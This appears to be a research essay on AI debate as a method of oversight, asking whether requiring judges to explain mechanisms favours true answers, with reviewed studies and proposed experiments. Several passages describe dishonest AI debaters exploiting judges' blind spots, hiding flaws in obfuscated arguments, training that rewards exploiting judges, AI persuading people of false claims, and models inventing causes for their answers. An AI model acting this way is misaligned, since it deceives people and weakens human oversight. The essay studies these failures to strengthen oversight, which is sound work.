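Some debate judges are probably overconfident enough to benefit from being asked to explain. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about scientific and technological developments that few non-experts know well, such as mirror molecules. In one group, 92 people chose between two statements, rated their confidence, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again. Before the debate, 41 per cent had chosen the true statement, but the group's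 average confidence was 58 out of 100. The researchers had sought a balance of people with true and false general beliefs about each topic, so these judges were wrong more often than judges of ordinary questions would be.

After the debate, 58 per cent were right. The published percentages imply that 19 of the 54 people who began wrong (about 35 per cent) changed to the true answer, while 4 of the 38 who began right (about 11 per cent) changed to the false one. When people instead questioned a single AI system that argued for one side, the changes in the two directions were about equally common.

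In this debate, then, the arguments that changed a judge's mind came mostly from the honest side. That is encouraging for mechanism requests, but those arguments succeeded without one. A request would affect debates where the arguments had fallen just short, and the balance between true and false arguments could be different there.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, provide some evidence about judges who begin unsure. Their 68 participants judged COVID-19 claims after debates in which the judge could question both AI debaters, who cited sources. The table separates the debates by the judge's initial confidence.

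| Initial confidence | Wrong judges who became right | Right judges who became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40) | 61.5% | 11.8% |
| Moderate (40–70) | 50.0% | 20.2% |
| Strong (70–100) | 33.3% | 13.1% |

Unsure judges who began wrong were almost twice as likely as confident ones to correct themselves, and unsure judges who began right were no more likely to switch to the wrong answer. If asking for a mechanism could make a confident judge unsure in the same way, it would favour the true answer. But the low-confidence results appear to rest on only about 60 debates, and the judge began wrong in about 26 of them. Moderately confident judges gave up right answers most often, which doesn't fit a simple rule that less confidence is better.

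Carro and colleagues found a similar tendency. Judges with lower confidence before the debate improved by about four percentage points more than judges with higher confidence, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. In both studies, people chose their own level of confidence. Someone who is unsure because they know the limits of their knowledge may weigh arguments well, but we can't assume that someone who has just struggled to explain a mechanism would do the same.

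### Why the truth might have an advantage

A true explanation of a mechanism holds up under further questions because each step has a cause and the answers all describe the same world, so they fit together. A false one must be wrong about the world somewhere, and its defender has to either admit the error or invent another claim to cover it, which the opponent can then question. In the tides debate, the honest debater can produce a harbour's tide table showing that high tides typically come about 12 hours and 25 minutes apart, and the dishonest debater would have to explain the second high tide.

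On this view, a request to explain a mechanism lowers confidence and also makes the mechanism the subject of the debate. A false answer is easiest to attack there, so the honest debater should have strong arguments more often than the dishonest one, even though both can make the request.

Some evidence suggests that false positions are harder to argue. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) reports that AI models were most persuasive when they defended positions that matched their own beliefs. According to *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), more persuasive debaters led judges to more accurate answers. Those debaters could read a science-fiction story that the judges couldn't see, but a debate about a mechanism may lack such a text to settle disputes.

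Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested how explicitly requiring an AI system to tell the truth affects its persuasiveness. Participants chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI system that argued for or against it. Without this requirement, GPT-4o raised people's belief by 11.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100 when it argued for the theory, and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. When the researchers instructed it to use only accurate arguments, the increase was 4.6 points and the decrease 11.0. Nearly all the theories were false, so the requirement mostly made the AI less persuasive when it argued for false claims.

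An opponent who exposes false claims might have some of the same effect in a debate. If so, asking for a mechanism would be most useful when followed by questions about specific, checkable steps, which a dishonest debater would find harder to answer without saying something false. Costello and colleagues didn't test this, since their participants talked to one AI system at a time.

### Why it might not

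The same experiments also suggest that unsure people don't naturally lean toward the truth. In the first study by Costello and colleagues, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Their belief in a conspiracy theory rose by an average of 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against, a difference that could easily be chance. Shifts of 40 points or more were more common toward the truth (16 per cent of people) than away from it (7 per cent). But a judge who has lost confidence in a correct answer may still accept whatever the next debater tells them.

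*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) also measures how well AI systems can mislead people. When two language models tried to persuade people of wrong answers in a quiz, again with no opponent to reply, people's accuracy was 15.1 and 17.5 percentage points lower than that of people nobody had tried to persuade.

A true answer can also be hard to explain in the time available. *The limits of AI safety via debate* gives the example of someone from 1800 who has to judge a claim that depends on electricity, computers and the internet. The essay first argues that this person could hardly verify the claim, then adds a correction that they wouldn't need to understand electricity fully to do so. This matters because debate is supposed to work by settling small disputes without teaching the judge everything. Asking for a mechanism partly undermines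 this by suggesting to the judge that an answer they can't explain is doubtful, when they may have good reason to accept it.

A true mechanism that survives every question helps only if the debaters also find the false step in the opposing account. A dishonest debater can hide that step in an obfuscated argument. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes prover-estimator debate as a response to this problem. One system breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true, so the second system can express doubt about an argument without finding its flaw. Simply asking for a mechanism does not protect against obfuscated arguments in this way.

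Judges' intuitions are also often right. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed earlier work that had been more optimistic about simple methods of human oversight, and found that people's knowledge of things the models didn't know had probably contributed to the good results. A request that makes people distrust such knowledge could remove an important safeguard. However, Recchia and colleagues expect this advantage to shrink as models become more capable, so undermining it may do less harm over time.

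A judge who checks only part of an argument can also do worse than one who checks nothing. In a small experiment, two Llama language models judged debates about fictional countries. They could put yes-or-no questions about claims in the debate to a third model, which had the full description of the countries. The larger judge ruled for the dishonest debater in 1.9 per cent of debates with no questions, 8.8 per cent with one, 9.4 per cent with two and 5.3 per cent with five. It made no mistakes with twenty questions, though on a much smaller set of 39 debates.

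Some of the new mistakes happened because the checker wrongly rejected statements by the honest debater. In others, the judge asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, learned that it was true, and took this as support for the debater's whole case. The first problem may be a fault of the experiment, but the second could easily arise with a mechanism request. A judge may trust the third step of a false explanation after working through two sound ones, or reject all of a true explanation after getting stuck on one step.

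### Mistakes that debaters can look for

So far, the calculation has treated the debate questions as randomly chosen. But trained debaters would choose which parts of a question to argue about and when to ask for a mechanism, so they could look for where a judge goes wrong.

In 2025, researchers at AISI treated this kind of systematic error as a weak point of debate. They considered a judge who gets a small share of questions wrong, where nobody knows which ones. One possible protection is to let the debater attacking a claim overwrite the judge's answers on up to that share of questions. The other debater can then win only with a case that holds up despite the judge's mistakes.

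It is hard to decide which questions the share refers to. Suppose a judge is wrong about 1 in 100 of the questions people usually ask. If training teaches a debater to steer every debate toward those questions, the judge could be wrong in most debates while still being right about 99 per cent of the usual questions. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises a similar worry about AI systems that do safety research. Optimisation removes the mistakes that human reviewers catch, so the mistakes that remain are mostly ones they miss.

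A dishonest debater could also look for true beliefs that the judge can't explain. Even if asking for mechanisms lowers confidence in false answers more than in true ones on average, the debater could ask only about true answers that judges hold firmly but explain badly, such as that there are two tides a day. An average over questions chosen by experimenters would miss this. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) gives a reason to expect such behaviour. Its authors think that, with current models and methods, training will by default teach debaters to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

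Restrictions might also help with mechanism requests. The rules could limit each debater to one request, or require a debater who asks the judge for a mechanism to give one for their own answer in the same turn. The second rule would make it risky for the dishonest debater to ask about tides, because they would have to commit to the one-bulge account before seeing the judge's reply. But it would also burden an honest debater whose true answer is hard to explain.

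### The missing experiment

An experiment to test whether the request favours the truth would need questions whose answers are known and depend on a mechanism. Most people's first answer should be false for half of the questions, as with the balloon, and true for the other half, as with the tides. Researchers would first try the questions on separate volunteers and match the two halves for confidence. Otherwise they might mistake an effect of strong confidence for an effect of being wrong. They would also need dozens of questions, because results from only a few could depend on the peculiarities of those questions.

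Each judge would see one debate, since explaining one thing can lower people's confidence about others. The researchers would randomly assign judges to four groups:

1. The honest debater asks the judge for the mechanism behind the false answer.
2. The dishonest debater asks the judge for the mechanism behind the true answer.
3. Nobody asks for a mechanism.
4. The judge explains something unrelated, such as how a helicopter takes off, and neither debater asks for a mechanism.

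The fourth group would show how much of any change comes from general doubt, effort or tiredness. The later arguments should be the same in every group, so that the person making the request doesn't also get a better case from it.

A test of mechanism requests would have to vary the order of speakers within each question. In the detective experiment, judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. But the honest side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the stories may have caused the difference. For each question, the debater who makes the request should speak next in half the debates and the opponent in the other half. This would show whether the request helps the debater who makes it or whoever speaks next.

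Judges would state the probability of each answer before the debate, after the opening statements, immediately after any explanation, after each later argument and at the end. These figures would give *k* and *L* directly. A general confidence rating like the one Carro and colleagues used wouldn't work, because a rating of 58 need not mean a 58 per cent chance. Judges would rate their understanding separately, to show whether it falls without a change in confidence. Some judges should give only the first and last probabilities, in case stating a figure repeatedly makes people reluctant to change it.

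The researchers would mainly compare two effects, each measured against the group in which nobody asks: the number of correct verdicts gained from the honest debater's request when the intuitive answer is false, and the number lost from the dishonest debater's request when the intuitive answer is true. If the two are equal, the request merely makes verdicts easier to change. The researchers should also report results for judges who didn't hold the intuitive answer, since a debater may ask for an explanation that only strengthens a judge's agreement with that debater.

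Such an experiment would need about 3,100 people, not counting the unrelated-explanation group. That is roughly 780 judges in each of the four groups being compared, enough to detect a ten-point difference between these two effects 80 per cent of the time if about half of all verdicts are correct. Liu and colleagues could establish the combined effect of their four devices with 369 people, but not the effect of any one device. The researchers would also need to report how many judges left each group, because people often abandon explanation tasks.

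In a first version, the researchers could write the requests and arguments themselves, which would show what a request does when nobody is choosing the best moment for it. In a second version, AI debaters trained to win could decide whether to ask, when to ask and about which step. If the request favoured the true answer in the first version but not in the second, dishonest debaters had probably learned which true beliefs people can't explain.

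## Language-model judges asked to explain a mechanism

Researchers could run such an experiment far more cheaply with a language model as the judge, and many debate experiments already use one. But the findings about zippers and tax policy come from studies of people and may not apply to a model. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people correct their judgements but did not help weaker AI models, so people and models can respond differently to the same method.

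### Whether a model gets stuck

People seem to lower their ratings of their own understanding partly because they get stuck when they try to explain a mechanism, but a language model rarely runs out of things to write. A model judge that wrongly predicts that a helium balloon will swing backward in an accelerating car can still write a fluent four-step explanation, and writing it may not reveal any gap.

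Models can detect some gaps. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) gives the example of a problem that asks for a total in dollars but states no price. When the researchers added only that the seller, Jones, was born in Ohio, a model replied that it couldn't determine the total. When they added an invented price of $3 for each item, it multiplied 14 by 3 and answered $42. Most people would probably also accept a price given in the question. But in similar tests, models sometimes wrote, incorrectly, that the source passage had stated the invented fact. A model that writes its own explanation can also invent whatever the next step needs, leaving no gap to detect.

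A model's good explanation is also weak evidence that it can use what it has explained. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) found that seven models defined concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time, but often failed to classify examples of those concepts, produce new ones or edit them. A model judge with this weakness might explain a mechanism well when asked in general terms but fail a question that applies it, such as which way the balloon would move if the car braked.

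*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) compared how often models' actions succeeded with how often their explanations of those actions were correct. When models tried to make compiled programs run better, their actions succeeded 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were correct. When they adjusted the settings of a machine-learning system, their explanations were correct 30 points more often than their actions succeeded. The explanations were coherent in both cases. Two tasks are too few to show when to expect each pattern, but the coherence of a judge's explanation evidently doesn't tell us whether it is correct.

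### Confidence before and after an answer

The closest equivalent to the human procedure is to ask a model how likely it is to solve a problem, let it answer, and then ask how likely the answer is to be right. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) did this with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models on questions about facts, logic and maths.

Kale measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a model states 80 per cent confidence in a set of answers and 60 per cent of them are right, the error is 0.20. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on maths problems, the error fell from 0.29 when confidence was stated before answering to 0.21 when it was stated afterwards. The score for how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.61 to 0.77, where guessing scores 0.5.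 Most of the other improvements were modest.

This is mildly encouraging, because working through a problem seems to give a model some information about whether it has succeeded. But calibration can improve either because the model becomes less confident in wrong answers or because it becomes more confident in right ones, and only the first would make a judge more willing to give up a false answer.

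The improvement also depends on the model. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, asked nine models the same two questions on 100 reasoning problems. Calibration error fell from 0.13 to 0.11 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but rose from 0.47 to 0.53 for Gemini 3 Flash and from 0.47 to 0.52 for Gemma 4.

On longer tasks, reviewing finished work may make a model worse at telling success from failure. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked AI agents to estimate their chances of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77 per cent success rate but succeeded only 22 per cent of the time. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than estimates made after it, although the difference wasn't always statistically significant. Calibration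 was best when the researchers told the agents to look for bugs. A debater might therefore do better to ask a model judge for the weakest step in its explanation, not just for the explanation.

People in the zipper experiments adjusted their ratings after seeing how they had done. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) describes work by Cash and colleagues in which language models were largely overconfident and struggled to adjust in this way. The survey says researchers have not observed this limitation in humans. This difference is the most direct reason to doubt that the human effect carries over to language models.

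### What reasoning does to confidence

None of these experiments asked for a mechanism, but others have varied whether a model reasons in writing before it answers. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, gave seven models, including GPT-4o, more than 15,000 questions from 57 subjects. Each model answered both directly and after writing at least three steps of reasoning. With reasoning, all seven gave a higher probability to the option they chose, and the increase was larger when that option was wrong. On questions where a model chose the same option both ways, calibration error rose with reasoning from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o.

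Fu and colleagues compare this with the finding that explaining an answer makes people believe it more. But the result may have a simpler explanation, because they measured the probability the model assigned to the next piece of text, not a confidence it stated. A model that has just written "so the balloon must move backward" will almost certainly choose "backward" next, however unsure it was at the start. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) asked a model that handles images and text to answer the same question repeatedly with its earlier reasoning still in view. After one round, the probability of its answer was close to 100 per cent.

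Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, gave 47 trick questions to Llama 3.1 8B, told it to reason to varying degrees, and asked it to state its confidence. Between no reasoning and the most reasoning, its accuracy rose from 46 to 74 per cent and its average confidence from about 95 to 98 per cent. The gap between confidence and accuracy therefore roughly halved, although the paper presents reasoning as a cause of overconfidence. The results deserve little weight in either direction, because only 42 per cent of responses were usable and the reported calibration errors are smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which is mathematically impossible.

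*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that reasoning can help. The study used six sets of questions to compare six models trained to reason at length with similar models without that training. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons, and their calibration improved as their reasoning went on. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to exploring alternatives and backtracking. Ordinary models also improved when examples guided them to do the same.

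Differences in how the models reason may explain much of the disagreement between these studies. A model that writes three steps toward one option resembles the baseball fans who explained only an Expos win, while a model that tries several approaches is more like the fans who also explained a win by a plausible rival. If so, asking a model judge to explain the mechanism behind its favoured answer could entrench that answer, and asking it to explain the mechanism behind each answer would be safer.

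### Confidence during a debate

Models that take part in a debate tend to become more confident of winning as it goes on. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 three-round policy debates among ten models, which privately estimated their chance of winning after each speech. Since one side wins and the other loses, these estimates should average 50 per cent, but they averaged 72.9 per cent after the opening speeches and 83.3 per cent after the closing ones. Even when models were told that they were debating an identical copy and had exactly a 50 per cent chance, the models' average estimate rose from 50 to 57 per cent.

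These models each had a side to defend in a debate, so their confidence may have risen because they wrote speeches for that side. A judge has no assigned side, but one that has to explain its first answer is also writing in support of a position. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) reports a similar rise in confidence among models discussing moral questions, whether or not they had changed their choice by the end. That study also measured the probability of the model's next output, so the text already in the model's context could account for some of the rise.

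Being challenged can make a language model less confident. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. The models were more confident in an answer because they had already chosen it, which made them reluctant to change it, but they also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, compared with advice that agreed. An opponent's request for a mechanism may look like criticism, so a model judge could lose confidence without finding anything wrong with its explanation. This might happen just as readily when its answer is true.

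Explanations from someone else can sway model judges as well as people. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, had 14 models judge answers to questions about images. The judges rejected 42 per cent of wrong answers that came without an explanation, but only 30 per cent when a plain explanation supported them. Rejections of correct answers also fell, from 23 to 13 per cent. Explanations therefore made the judges more accepting without clearly changing how well they could tell right answers from wrong ones. Generic text unrelated to the question did not have this effect.

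Telling judges to answer the question themselves before judging helped somewhat, but the benefit varied between models. This is a little like asking a judge for a mechanism before the debate starts. However, the judges read someone else's explanation, so the experiment can't show what happens when they write their own.

### Six models and a seventeen-year-old's answer

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, October 2026) examined how models explain their mistakes. Six models read three short handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness and tried to match them to their writers, who were 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer, and the 45-year-old had written about hockey tickets. Random matching would get a third of the assignments right on average.

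The first two columns of figures are for the plain version of the task. In that version and two others, Lee then revealed the true ages and asked each model what had led to its guesses. The last column gives the share of those explanations that mention stereotypes.

| Model | Assignments correct | Average stated confidence | Explanations mentioning stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 19% |
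| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 14% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 60% |

DeepSeek V4 gave the 17-year-old's answer to an adult in 90 per cent of sessions. Once told the truth, it often explained its error in detail, for example by saying that it had treated enthusiasm for sport as a sign of youth. Lee concludes that how well a model diagnoses its errors doesn't track how well it judges. The table supports that, but it doesn't show that self-critical models judge worse. GPT-4o was almost as inaccurate and hardly mentioned stereotypes, while DeepSeek had more errors to explain than any other model. Lee's measure, a count of a word stem, also can't distinguish an admission of stereotyping from other uses of the word.

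Stated confidence was also a poor predictor of whether an individual answer was correct. Across four versions of the task, higher confidence went with slightly better accuracy for Claude Fable 5 and worse accuracy for Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o. All these results come from three short texts about one topic, so the percentages may reflect those texts more than the models in general.

The models carried nothing from one session to the next, so the study couldn't test whether explaining a mistake improves later judgements. Lee suggests showing the answers again in a new order after the reveal, within the same session. But by then the model has read who wrote each one, so it could succeed by repeating what it was told. The second round would need new texts whose style is equally misleading.

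One result suggests that reminding a judge of a relevant fact might help it more than asking it to explain. When Lee added a sentence reminding models that writers adapt their style to their readers, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 63 to 84 per cent, but the three weakest models did not improve. An honest debater may similarly have to point out a fact the judge has overlooked, and even that may help only a judge able to use it.

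### Whether the explanation is the reason for the answer

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a model's explanation of its own answer isn't a record of how it reached that answer. When someone asks a model why it answered as it did, it generates the explanation the same way it generated the answer, by predicting text, which need not describe the calculations behind the answer.

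Later work mostly supports the warning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted text into a model's written reasoning that gave a reason to leave out an obvious answer, such as Einstein. The inserted text affected the model's answers, but the model could give a different, invented cause when explaining them. *State over Tokens* (2025) lists further studies in which a model's written reasoning left out factors that had affected its answer.

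Sarkar's title is too strong, however. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit a text so that their own decision about it would change. Larger models were better at this, so their explanations contain some information about what their decisions depend on. Some prompts made the explanations more convincing but less faithful.

Asking a judge for a mechanism means asking how the balloon moves, not how the judge arrived at "backward". A model can explain the movement correctly however it reached its verdict. But if it chose "backward" because one debater sounded authoritative, exposing a flaw in its account of air pressure may not change the verdict.

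### A direct test

Researchers can make several copies of a model judge at the same point in a debate and treat each one differently, which they can't do with a person. Every copy would first state the probability of each answer and rate its own understanding. One copy would then explain the mechanism behind its favoured answer, and another would explain a mechanism for both answers. A third would write something unrelated of the same length, and a fourth would only be asked to reply to "Are you sure?" Every copy would then give its probabilities and rating again.

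The fourth copy matters because the models are sensitive to criticism. If the fourth copy's confidence fell as far as that of the copy that explained its answer, the explanation would have added nothing. A fifth copy could read the first copy's explanation, labeled as someone else's. This would show whether any change comes from the content of the explanation or from the judge treating it as its own.

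Researchers would mainly measure the change in stated probability, separately for judges whose first answer was false and those whose first answer was true. They could also record the probability of the next output, but they shouldn't treat it as the judge's confidence, because the explanation itself raises it. Experts would mark the first false or missing step in each explanation. If confidence fell further after flawed explanations than after sound ones, the judge would be responding to flaws in the explanation.

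Each copy would then be given the same argument from the honest or the dishonest debater, to show which debater benefits from any doubt. The test would need hundreds of questions that the judge sometimes gets wrong, and several models, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash behaved so differently when asked for their confidence twice.
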